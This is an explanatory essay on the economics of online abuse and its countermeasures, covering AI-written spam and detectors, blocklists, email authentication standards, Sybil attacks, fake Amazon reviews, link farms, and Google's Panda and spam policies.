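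Ramachandran and colleagues searched four months of votes for groups of accounts that voted alike, and identified 1.1 million suspect accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. Their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing ones, which providers had designed to find accounts that send spam. Rao and Reiley called the 1.1 million "sleeper accounts", which suggests that spammers had created them for later use. Ramachandran and colleagues called them "potentially compromised", which would mean that many belonged to real people. If so, a provider should discount their votes but can't simply close the accounts. Either way, counting votes is safe only if a spammer can't cheaply gain control of many voters.

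### How much malicious email does AI write?

For a study at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference, researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda ran AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a machine wrote a given email, but email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was almost certainly written by people. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains how the team used this older email to measure how often the detectors mistook human writing for AI. Before this large run, the team also tested the detectors on emails it had generated with AI.

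By April 2025, AI had written an estimated minimum of 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal typically writes to a senior employee, such as a finance chief, and asks for a transfer of money. These estimates are cautious because they come from the most precise of three detectors, which was set up to avoid false alarms. However, the detector's error rate was measured on mail written in 2022. If people have since picked up phrases from AI, the detector may now flag more human writing than it did then.

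Attackers seem to have used AI mainly to polish their English and to produce several wordings of the same message, perhaps to see which worked best. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but their tone was no more urgent. Wei Hao, the lead author, said in Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025) that the better writing makes spam harder to detect. That is plausible, but the study could not show it, because it covered only malicious emails that Barracuda had already detected, including the half of the spam that was AI-written.

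### Do filters now catch less?

An early experiment suggested that they might. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) took spam that the free filter SpamAssassin had caught and asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to reword it. They then ran it through the filter again, once with the original headers and once with most of them removed.

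| Test | Unaltered spam the filter missed | Reworded spam it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original headers | 38.3% | 9.4% (107 of 1,135) |
| Most headers removed | 91% | 73.7% (101 of 137) |

The reworded messages all came from spam the filter had originally caught, so the two columns can't be compared directly. The paper's headline result, 73.7%, comes from the few messages that the filter could still recognise without their headers. With the headers in place, the filter still caught more than 90% of the reworded spam. The spam was almost twenty years old and the filter ran on its default settings, so Josten and Weis could not be sure how much of the result was due to the rewording. Replacing suspicious words with milder ones got at most 0.4% through, so the AI was doing more than swapping words.

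Commercial filters have performed very differently in tests. Researchers at Teesside University tried 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 on three providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. All three received the same emails, so the gap must come from the filters, and the test gives little evidence on whether AI wording made the emails harder to catch. AegisAI's *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* reports that AI-written emails got past traditional filters at nearly double the rate of human-written ones, and that the AI-written share of phishing rose from 2.8% to 13.9% during 2025. AegisAI was using these figures to launch a competing product.

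The most useful figure would be the share of malicious mail that reached inboxes before and after 2022. The large providers could calculate it, but Ferrara noted in 2019 that they keep their filtering methods secret, partly so that spammers can't study them. The published evidence shows that AI rewording can defeat a filter that relies on wording, but not that people now receive more spam.

AI can also do the filtering. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested AI at both writing and detecting phishing emails. Emails that AI wrote for individual targets had a 54% success rate, the same as those written by human experts. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, detected 97.25% of the phishing emails in a set of 381 messages, with no false positives. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise phishing, including some messages that had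 fooled people, but very weak evidence about false positives, because only 18 of the 381 messages were legitimate. A filter that wrongly rejected one legitimate email in ten would have about a 15% chance of getting all 18 right.

### Can a filter simply reject AI-written text?

Detectors of AI text have become much better at recognising unaltered output. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. Detectors do far worse on altered text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested the same two detectors on 642 research-paper abstracts. They had an AI model polish or rewrite the abstracts, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text to get it past detectors.

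| Text | Share flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013 to 2015 | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023 to 2025 | 9% to 15% |
| Human abstracts that AI had polished | 38% to 80% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the article | 84% to 97% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 4% or less |

A scientist who asks AI to improve her prose is therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole abstract and then disguises it. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanizer preserved the meaning, which matters more in a scientific abstract than in spam. A watermark in the text would remove the need to guess from style, but it would have the same limits as image watermarks.

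Even when a detector is accurate, many of its flags can be wrong if AI-written items are rare. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 items are AI-written, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human writing. It correctly flags 475 of the 500 AI-written items but also flags 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so one flag in six is wrong. The table shows the results for other shares of AI-written items and other detection rates, with the false-positive rate kept at 1%.

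| AI-written share | Share of these detected | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 95% | about 48 | about 100 | 32% |
| 5% | 4% | 20 | 95 | 17% |

In the last row, everyone who uses AI also uses a humanizer, so most of the people the detector flags wrote the text themselves.

A text that is correctly flagged as AI-written may not be abusive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Its detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, but 56% of applicants in 2025 sent at least one that was mainly AI-written. The programme had banned AI, so these applicants were breaking a rule, but they were real people applying for real places, and their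 use of AI had little to do with their test scores. Rejecting them all would have removed 69% of international applicants and 39% of Americans without selecting the stronger candidates. Outside admissions, most people who use AI to write an email or a report aren't breaking any rule.

Suppose that 100 of the 500 AI-written items in the sample of 10,000 are abusive, and that the detector catches them at the same rate as the other 400. Of its 570 flags, 95 would be for abusive AI-written items, 380 for harmless AI-written ones and 95 for human writing, so only one flag in six would identify AI-written abuse. The detector would also miss abuse that people write themselves. In Barracuda's 2025 data, rejecting only the emails identified as AI-written would have let through about half the spam and 86% of the business email compromise.

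## Why did judging the sender stop more spam than judging the message?

Yahoo used blocklists of sending machines to reject about 80% of the mail that reached its servers in 2011, Rao and Reiley reported. Its content filters had to check only the remaining 20%.

That comparison makes the blocklists look somewhat better than they were, because they ran first and caught the easy cases. A content filter would probably have caught many of the same messages. Refusing 80% of a mailing multiplies a spammer's break-even response rate by five. If only about 1% of spam reached Yahoo's users, the later checks multiplied that rate by another twenty. But the blocklists needed only one quick lookup per message, and spammers couldn't evade them by changing the wording.

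### Addresses and blocklists

A spammer can put any name in the "From" line of an email, but he has much less choice about his IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Before accepting any mail, the receiving server sends a hard-to-guess number to the IP address the sender has given and waits for a reply based on it. If that address is false, the sender never receives the number, so the spammer needs a machine that really is at that address. He can't make up new addresses either, because internet registries hand them out in blocks to network operators.

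Since the late 1990s, mail providers have shared what they know about bad addresses, roughly like this:

1. The operator of a blocklist sets up spam traps, email addresses that belong to nobody and so cannot have asked for any mail. Many operators also collect complaints from users.
2. When a machine sends mail to the traps, the operator adds its IP address to the list.
3. A mail server somewhere else gets a connection from, say, 203.0.113.7. It reverses the four numbers, adds the blocklist's own domain name and looks up the result in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that browsers use to find websites.
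4. If the lookup returns an answer, the address is on the list and the server can refuse the message before the text arrives. If there is no such entry, the message goes on to the next check.
5. The operator removes the address once the spam stops.

Listing a machine that has spammed one recipient therefore protects everyone who uses the list. It also hinders the spammer more than blocking a message does, because he can rewrite a message for free but has to find another machine.

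### Botnets and the price of a fresh start

Botnets made it easy for spammers to find other machines to send from when one was blocked. Someone who controls 100,000 hijacked home computers has 100,000 addresses, most of which have never sent spam before. Home internet providers also reassign addresses from time to time, so a computer on a blocklist might have a clean address the next day, while its old address passed to a household that had done nothing wrong.

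List operators responded by adding addresses within minutes instead of days. They also listed whole ranges of household addresses in advance, because home computers normally send mail through a provider's server and have little reason to contact the recipient's server directly. Many internet providers blocked these direct connections. Spammers then opened or hijacked webmail accounts, because no provider could refuse all mail from Yahoo or Gmail without blocking too many legitimate messages. The webmail firms limited how many messages new accounts could send and closed accounts with suspicious activity.

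All of these measures raise the same term in the spammer's costs:

added cost per message = cost of replacing an identity / messages sent before receivers block it

Suppose a spammer buys a new domain name for $10. If he can send a million messages before anyone blocks it, the domain adds only one cent to the cost of each thousand messages. If receivers block it after 10,000 messages, it adds a dollar per thousand, at least twice what retail spam cost in total. If they block it after 100, it adds $100 per thousand. Faster blocklists and sending limits therefore work even when identities stay cheap, because a spammer can send fewer messages from each one.

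### Tying a message to a domain

IP addresses are a rather poor way to identify honest senders. Hundreds of companies may send newsletters through one mailing service and share its addresses, and a company that changes services loses the reputation it built at the old addresses. A company keeps its domain name when it changes services, but email's original design let anyone write any domain in the "From" line, so any fraudster could use a bank's domain and benefit from its reputation.

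Three standards for sender authentication, known as SPF, DKIM and DMARC, deal with this. Suppose that a message claims to come from bank.example. The receiving server checks it as follows:

1. **SPF.** Every message has a return address for delivery failures, which readers don't normally see. The owner of a domain can publish a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. The server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it.
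2. **DKIM.** The sending server adds a digital signature and names the domain that signed. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and verifies the signature. If someone has changed the signed parts of the message on the way, the check fails.
3. **DMARC.** The server compares the domain in the visible "From" line with the domains that passed the first two checks. At least one of them has to match.
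4. If neither matches, the server looks up the policy that bank.example has published. "None" asks for delivery as usual, "quarantine" usually sends the message to the spam folder, and "reject" asks the server to refuse it. The bank can also ask for reports of the failures.

The third step, DMARC, is necessary because a fraudster can pass the first two with his own domain. He puts that domain in the return address and the signature, and the bank's domain in the "From" line, the only one the reader sees. DMARC catches this mismatch, but it doesn't catch a fraudster who registers bank-secure.example and uses it throughout, because he owns that domain. The receiver can still link complaints to it.

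Legitimate mail can also fail these checks. A forwarded message arrives from the forwarder's server, which isn't on the original domain's list of approved servers, and a mailing list that adds a line at the bottom of a message may break its signature.

### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

Most legitimate mail was authenticated in some way long before anyone required it. In 2013, 91.4% of non-spam mail to Gmail was authenticated, according to Google figures reported in TechRadar's *Security measures successfully reducing online spam and phishing*. Spammers could hide among the legitimate senders who neglected to authenticate their mail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75% after Gmail began to require some form of authentication in 2022. Kumaran, who managed Gmail's security,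 announced stricter rules for large senders, and Yahoo adopted similar ones.

Since February 2024 the rules have applied to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says these bulk senders must pass both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and use a "From" domain that matches their SPF or DKIM domain. Marketing messages need a one-click way to unsubscribe. Senders should keep their spam report rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 people in a mailing of 5,000. Google counts mail from all of a company's subdomains together, so a company can't stay under the 5,000-message threshold by splitting a mailing between them. A sender who reaches that threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

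The penalties depend on the violation. Mail that fails authentication may bounce or go to the spam folder. A sender with too many complaints has more of its mail miss the inbox, and if its complaint rate exceeds 0.3%, it also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that rate for seven days. MediaPost reported that Gmail was due to start rejecting a percentage of the mail that broke the rules in April 2024. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025 with temporary and permanent rejections, and its notice of the change was still in place in 2026.

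Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* lists the first results Google released, in October 2024. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same drop, Gmail still received more than 140 billion unauthenticated messages over the period.

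These figures measure compliance with authentication rules, not the amount of spam. The count of unauthenticated messages falls when a shop turns on DKIM for its newsletter, even though its customers get the same newsletter. It also falls when a spammer sets up authentication for a domain he owns.

A later Google figure comes closer to measuring abuse. In *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024), Google reported that users had flagged 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credited security features from the past year and described two new AI models, one of which blocked 20% more spam than before, but did not mention the bulk-sender rules. Those rules may well have helped the models by giving them more reliable information about senders, but nobody outside Google can tell how much.

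Many senders did only the minimum. According to Dark Reading's *Time to Get Strict With DMARC*, the number of domains with a DMARC record rose by 60% in two months around the deadline, but the share that asked receivers to quarantine or reject failures fell from 18% to under 14% within a year. Most of the new domains used the setting "none", which meets Google's requirement without requesting that receivers block anything. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* found the same among its own customers. Companies and their advisers feared that a small mistake in the settings would keep their own mail from reaching recipients.

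### Why newcomers have to pay

Authentication ties a message to a name, but a sender with a bad reputation can still switch to a new name. An identity that costs almost nothing to replace is called a cheap pseudonym. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a simple game to work out how much such identities harm a community.

In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the partner loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see what each name has done in the past, but not who is behind it.

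When nobody can change names, cooperation is easy to sustain, because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a cheat can take his two points and come back as a newcomer. He has gained one point more than he would have by cooperating, so coming back has to cost him at least a point. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers pay dues: they cooperate with established players, who cheat them part of the time. If a tenth of the players leave each round, cheating newcomers in about 58% of these meetings is enough to make changing names unprofitable. The average payoff per round then falls from 1 to:

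1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, this comes to about 0.95, a loss of 5%. If a quarter leave, the loss is 14%. Distrust therefore does the most damage in open communities with many newcomers, and honest newcomers bear the loss because of what others might do.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a community can avoid this by trusting newcomers until someone cheats and only then becoming suspicious, provided nobody ever makes a mistake. They proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than putting newcomers at a disadvantage. A few malicious players have much the same effect as mistakes.

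Email providers treat newcomers similarly. Google advises bulk senders to increase their volume gradually, and it scheduled earlier enforcement for domains with no history of bulk mail. A spammer who keeps changing domains has to start over each time, though a new company with an honest newsletter also has to wait to reach its full audience.

The model leaves out theft, though. Its cheats start again with an empty record, whereas a hijacked computer or webmail account comes with its owner's good one, so the thief avoids the distrust that newcomers face. This probably explains why botnets were so effective against blocklists, and why providers had to watch for sudden changes in the behaviour of old addresses as well as distrust new ones.

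Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, which wastes less than mistreating newcomers. But a fee high enough to deter rich cheats will keep out poor honest people. They preferred an identifier that each person could get only once for a given community. An intermediary would check who the person was, then sign the identifier without seeing it, so that even the intermediary couldn't link the identifier to the person. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) proposes something similar for online discussion, using recent tools such as personhood credentials, which certify that an account belongs to a distinct human being.

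### One person with many names

An abuser can also use many names at once. In 2002 Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, considered networks in which computers rely on several supposedly independent strangers, for instance to store copies of a file. If one attacker is behind all of the strangers, the copies give no protection. Douceur asked how a participant could tell whether two identities belonged to different parties, and proved four limits on what is possible without a trusted authority:

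- A participant can set each identity a task, such as a computational puzzle, that takes most of an ordinary machine's capacity. An attacker with fifty times that capacity can still pass as fifty participants.
- If the participant doesn't test all the identities at the same moment, the attacker can reuse one machine for each test in turn and create as many identities as he likes.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of attackers can vouch for any number of false identities.
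- If members don't coordinate their tests, even an attacker with one ordinary machine can multiply. With 1,000 honest members and a rule that ten must vouch for each newcomer, he can get 100 identities accepted.

Douceur concluded that in a large network without a central authority, such attacks are always possible in practice. Spammers who used their own webmail accounts to vote "not spam" exploited this weakness. It also threatens search engines that count links as votes, and the lists of vouched-for contributors that some open-source projects keep.

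Blocklists also relied on an authority, even though many of them had no official standing and no power to register anybody. Douceur noted that systems which identify machines by IP address implicitly depend on the organisations that allocate the addresses, and he warned that unrelated technical changes could undermine these systems. IPv6, the newer addressing system, is an example. It gives a single household more addresses than the entire old system had, so list operators can't block them one at a time and have to block ranges.

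Even a trusted authority needs a way to make sure that each person gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur doesn't offer one. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive.

### Fake reviews

Amazon can require reviewers to have an account and to have bought the product, which makes inventing a thousand customers expensive. Sellers who want fake praise can still meet both requirements by recruiting real customers. They advertise a product in a private Facebook group, a member buys it and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price, sometimes with a few dollars extra.

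In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) collected data on these Facebook groups by hand, then tracked the products' reviews, ratings, sales rank, advertising and prices on Amazon. The Facebook collection ran from October 2019 to July 2020 and produced a sample of about 1,500 products, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The largest categories were beauty, health and kitchen products. The researchers could see which sellers were asking for fake reviews, whereas most earlier studies relied on guesses from the reviews themselves.

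Ratings and review numbers rose when a seller started buying reviews, but the rise in ratings lasted only two to four weeks. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but on average only after more than 100 days, too late to prevent their effect. Sellers might also have been advertising more or cutting prices at the same time, so He and colleagues studied a short period when Amazon sharply changed its policy on deleting reviews. Some sellers therefore kept their purchased reviews while similar sellers did not, and comparing them showed that the reviews had a large effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many customers had bought something worse than they expected.

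Reputation failed here even though the accounts were hard to replace, because their owners would lend them out for the price of a kitchen gadget. A reputation system therefore works only if identities are hard to steal or rent as well as hard to replace.

However, one of the researchers told Nautilus that sellers have to buy their reviews from a relatively small number of people, so products with bought reviews end up sharing reviewers. By mapping which accounts had reviewed which products, the team could identify these products with high accuracy. Since rewording the reviews does not defeat this method, a seller would have to recruit new reviewers, which is slower and more expensive.

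AI has made the wording even easier to vary. Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* examined about 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products and classified 909 of them as AI-written. Of those 909, 93% had Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. Some may have come from honest customers who wanted help with their writing, but the badge cannot show whether a review is honest.

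Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024, according to figures collected by Capital One and reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). That number measures how much Amazon caught, so it would rise if sellers tried to post more fake reviews.

A marketplace may also have less reason to catch fake reviews than a mail provider has to catch spam, because it takes a commission on the sales that fake reviews bring in, while spam earns the mail provider nothing. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) models how shoppers respond to reviews they only partly trust. In its simulations, fake reviews hurt shoppers, honest sellers and ultimately the platform. Yet quietly removing the fakes, as Amazon does, reduced the platform's short-run revenue more than any other policy in the study, UCLA Anderson Review reports. Removal ends the inflated sales, and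 shoppers who don't know about it have no reason to trust the remaining reviews more.

### Innocent senders and large providers

When a content filter makes a mistake, it may lose one badly worded email, but a mistaken blocklist entry can block everything a sender writes. The victims include small firms that share a server with a spammer, and people who run their own mail server in a range of addresses that a list operator has blocked entirely. They tend to find out, because a server that refuses a message normally returns an error to the sender, while a message sent to a spam folder produces no error. Getting off the list can still take days, and the sender has to persuade someone who has little to lose by refusing.

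Large providers can judge senders better than small ones. A firm with hundreds of millions of mailboxes will receive thousands of messages from a new spammer's address within minutes, while a university's mail server may receive only one. According to Rao and Reiley, the three largest webmail firms raised their combined market share from 55% in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. Better spam protection was probably one reason, though free storage and the spread of smartphones must have mattered too.

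Size also gave these firms the power to make senders comply. The authentication standards had been available for years, but millions of domains adopted DMARC only when Google and Yahoo threatened to reject their mail. A small provider that made the same threat would mainly have lost its own users' mail. But a company that Gmail wrongly rejects has no other way to email Gmail users, and must meet any new conditions Google sets.

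## How did search engines respond to content farms?

Readers find a content farm's pages through search engines, so there is no delivery for a mail filter or blocklist to stop. A search engine can remove these pages from its results, but ranking them lower is often enough, because a page that few searchers see earns almost nothing.

### How a content farm makes money

The best-documented example is Demand Media, a Californian company that owned the how-to site eHow. It sold shares to the public in January 2011 and so had to explain its business to investors. Demand Media's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2011, describes a process that went roughly like this:

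1. Software studied what people typed into search engines and picked topics that advertisers would pay to appear beside. The company went ahead only if it expected an article to earn more than a set minimum return.
2. Freelancers checked and edited the proposed titles. Other freelancers claimed the titles and wrote the articles, often for about $15 each, according to Nieman Lab. Editors then checked the text.
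3. Most articles went on eHow, where about 54% of page views in 2011 came from Google searches.
4. The company sold advertising on the pages, much of it through Google, which accounted for 33% of its revenue that year.

The sum resembles the one for spam:

page views needed = cost of the page / advertising revenue per view

Demand Media's own sites earned $15.14 per thousand page views in 2011, or about 1.5 cents per view. A $15 article therefore needed about 990 views to pay for its writer, plus more to cover editing and overheads. At two views a day, reaching 990 would take about sixteen months, which is feasible for an article on a lasting topic such as how to unblock a drain. A page that software writes for five cents would need only three or four views to cover that cost.

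An analyst quoted in Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011) estimated that Demand Media produced two million articles in a year. Some were useful, while others covered topics such as how to put on a Speedo. The chief executive strongly denied that the company was a content farm, and it was not a spammer in the ordinary sense, since its pages gave readers some kind of answer to a question they had asked. Critics complained that these pages crowded out better ones, which is much harder to prove than that an email is junk.

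### Links as votes

Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, so spammers filled pages with popular search terms, sometimes in invisible text. Google's founders added a measure called PageRank, which treats a link as a vote for the page it points to and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves score well. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of a page *p* as:

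r(p) = α × (sum of r(q) / ω(q) over all pages q that link to p) + (1 − α) / N

Here *N* is the number of pages on the web, ω(q) is the number of links on page *q*, and α is usually 0.85. Each page passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Every page also receives an equal share of the remaining 15%, even if no other page links to it.

Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page starts with a score of one third. Applying the formula to all three repeatedly until the scores stop changing gives 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C. B's score, for example, is 0.85 × 0.388 / 2 + 0.05 = 0.215. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores much higher because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A.

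The equal share is what makes a link farm work. Someone who creates a thousand pages receives a thousand of these shares and can direct them all to one page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how much this gains. If *k* supporting pages link to a target page, the target links back to them, and nobody outside the farm links to any of them, the target's score is:

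(αk + 1) / ((1 + α)N)

A page with 100 supporting pages scores about 310 times as high as a page with no incoming links, and one with 1,000 scores about 3,070 times as high. The score grows almost in proportion to the number of supporting pages, which cost very little. Douceur had found the same weakness in computer networks.

TrustRank, the method that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, takes the free share away from unknown pages and gives it to a few sites that a person has checked:

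1. A program ranks sites by how much of the web someone could reach by following links from them.
2. A person examines the top candidates and selects the good ones as seeds.
3. The seeds divide the whole 15% between them, and every other site starts with nothing.
4. The program runs the PageRank calculation as before. Trust flows along links from the seeds, weakening by 15% at each step and splitting wherever a site links to several others.

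A link farm that no trusted site links to, directly or through others, now scores zero, whether it has ten pages or ten million.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed in 2003. They checked 1,250 candidates by hand and kept 178 as trusted sites, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, government or company. They then sorted the sites into twenty groups by PageRank, and again by TrustRank, and inspected a sample from each group. Spam made up nearly 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest PageRank group and half in the ninth and tenth. The samples from the top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam.

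One of the TrustRank researchers did all the judging himself, after watching professional spam-hunters work. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them no trust, however good they were. These sites had already ranked low, but TrustRank, like the email providers, makes newcomers wait until someone established vouches for them.

Spammers could also get links from trusted sites by posting on unmoderated message boards or by publishing something useful with hidden links to their other pages. They could buy links too. In February 2011 the New York Times reported that thousands of paid links on unrelated sites had helped the retailer J.C. Penney reach the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". The company said it had not authorised the links.

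In April 2012 Google released a change called Penguin, which lowered the ranking of sites that appeared to have bought or exchanged links. Google said that it noticeably affected about 3.1% of English-language searches. But site owners do not control who links to them, so a rival could buy bad links to an honest site and hope that Google would punish it. In October 2012 Google introduced a tool that let owners disown such links. Since a new version in 2016, Penguin has mainly ignored suspicious links instead of demoting the whole site. Bought links that are ignored neither help the buyer's site nor harm a rival's, but buyers who lose only their payment may try again.

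### Panda and the fall of eHow

Penguin could do little about a site like eHow, which had plenty of genuine links. Google had dealt with such sites a year earlier by trying to judge their quality. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a change, soon known as Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google meant it to move sites that copied others or added little down in the rankings, and to move sites with original reporting and research up.

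Two senior Google engineers told Wired how the company had defined quality. Google showed sites to outside testers and asked questions such as whether they would be comfortable giving the site their credit card details. Engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from the rest. In May, Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) gave publishers a list of similar questions. One asked whether a site chose its topics out of genuine interest or by guessing what would rank well. The latter is a fair description of Demand Media's first step.

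Google had some independent evidence that Panda was lowering the right sites. A week earlier it had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their own results. Panda had not used this data, yet it addressed 84% of the several dozen domains that users blocked most. People who install such an extension are probably more annoyed by content farms than most, and the comparison doesn't measure how many good sites Panda lowered by mistake. The data stopped being an independent test in April, when Google (2011) extended Panda to all English-language users and began using data on blocked sites in some rankings. In August, Google extended Panda to more languages, noticeably affecting 6% to 9% of searches in most of them (Google, *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, 2011).

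The first version of Google's Panda update missed eHow, the best-known content farm. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, showed this with data from Sistrix, a firm that tracks search rankings, which also showed that competitors such as Mahalo had fallen. The April version did reach eHow, and Sistrix measured a 66% drop in the site's visibility on Google over two months, according to Adweek's *Demand Media*. Demand Media, eHow's owner, admitted that some of its sites had lost search traffic but called outside estimates "significantly overstated" in a statement reprinted in TheDomains' *Demand Media Issues Statement on Google's Panda & Its Effect on eHow* (2011).

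Both sides may have been right, because Sistrix measured rankings and the company measured visits, many of which did not come from Google. Demand Media later reported a 20% fall in search referrals, according to Fortune. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* put the loss of traffic at nearly 25% between January and July 2011. Over the same year the share price fell from a high of $24.57 to $5.62. The company's annual results look much healthier:

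| Demand Media | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views on its own sites | 6.8 billion | 8.2 billion | 10.4 billion |
| Revenue per thousand of these views | $10.69 | $13.45 | $15.14 |
| Revenue from content and media | $107.7 million | $152.9 million | $205.5 million |
| Net loss for the whole company | $22.5 million | $5.3 million | $18.5 million |

Content revenue at eHow's parent company rose by a third in the year of Google's Panda update, and eHow's share of company revenue rose from 25% to 31%. The company had started the year with far more traffic than a year earlier, and it earned more from each view. Its loss also grew, but that is poor evidence that Panda hurt the company, because share-based pay rose by $19 million, more than the increase in the loss.

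The damage took longer to appear in Demand Media's accounts. comScore figures in the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* show that eHow's monthly American visitors fell 34%, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013. In early 2014, revenue from the company's own sites, excluding a business it had bought, was 32% lower than a year before, according to TheDomains' *Demand Reports Registrar Revenue Up 11 But eHow Content Continues To Decline* (2014). Later that year the company wrote off $232 million of goodwill in its content business. Panda was probably the main cause, though readers were also moving to phones and social media, where such pages earned less.

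Panda therefore worked against its main target, and the effect lasted. By late 2011 Demand Media was already removing old articles and changing how it produced new ones. Demand Media could not cheaply replace eHow's years of links and library of articles, whereas a blocked spammer can just buy another domain.

Google could also have cut off the money, as streaming services now do by withholding royalties on fake plays. It supplied much of the advertising on eHow under a contract that ran until 2014, and in the last quarter of 2011 it signed a deal with Demand Media for YouTube videos. Google had reasons to dislike eHow's articles in its search results, but it earned money from the advertisements beside them.

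### Honest sites that lost readers

Google's Panda update lowered the rankings of sites of all sizes in many industries, according to Search Engine Land's *Lookback* (2024). Some publishers complained that sites that had copied their articles now ranked above them. These complaints filled Google's forum for site owners, and Google publicly asked for examples to help it detect the copies, according to Wikipedia's *Google Panda*.

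Panda's mistakes could affect many pages because it rated whole sites. Google warned publishers that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest, and advised them to improve, remove or move those pages. As intended, this made it risky for content farms to publish in volume, but a newspaper with a neglected archive faced the same risk. Honest publishers could not get a mistake corrected just by asking Google, because Panda was an automatic ranking change. They had to guess what was wrong, fix it and wait for Google to reassess the site.

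HouseFresh, a small site that buys and tests air purifiers, reported in May 2024 that it had lost 91% of its traffic from Google. Its owners argued that well-known magazines were outranking it with recommendations for products they had barely tested. This is one site's account of its own losses, but a ranking system that favors established names will tend to produce such cases.

### Mass production and rented reputations

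In March 2024 Google (2024) introduced three new spam policies. One covers buying an expired domain to exploit its old reputation. Another covers "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The earlier rule covered automatically generated text, but the new one applies whether people, machines or both write the pages. Google therefore does not need to prove that a page is AI-written, and a business can use AI to write helpful content without breaking the rule.

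This approach avoids most of the problems of AI-text detectors, but it requires Google to judge a page's purpose. A travel company with a page for every town in Spain may be trying to help people find hotels, to attract search traffic, or quite possibly both. Google relies on automated systems, with human reviewers where needed, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

In the first round of enforcement, 837 sites vanished from Google within days, according to Ian Nuttall, a search consultant who was monitoring about 49,000 sites. Together they had been getting an estimated 20 million visits a month from search. In April Google said its ranking changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected. Only Google can check that figure, which depends on its own definition of low quality.

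The third policy, on "site reputation abuse", covers third-party pages that use a host site's reputation to rank. For example, a newspaper might let an outside firm run coupon pages under the newspaper's web address in return for a share of the sales. The firm gets to use a reputation it could not have built, which the newspaper took years to earn. Shoppers who lend their Amazon accounts to sellers of kitchen gadgets make a similar trade.

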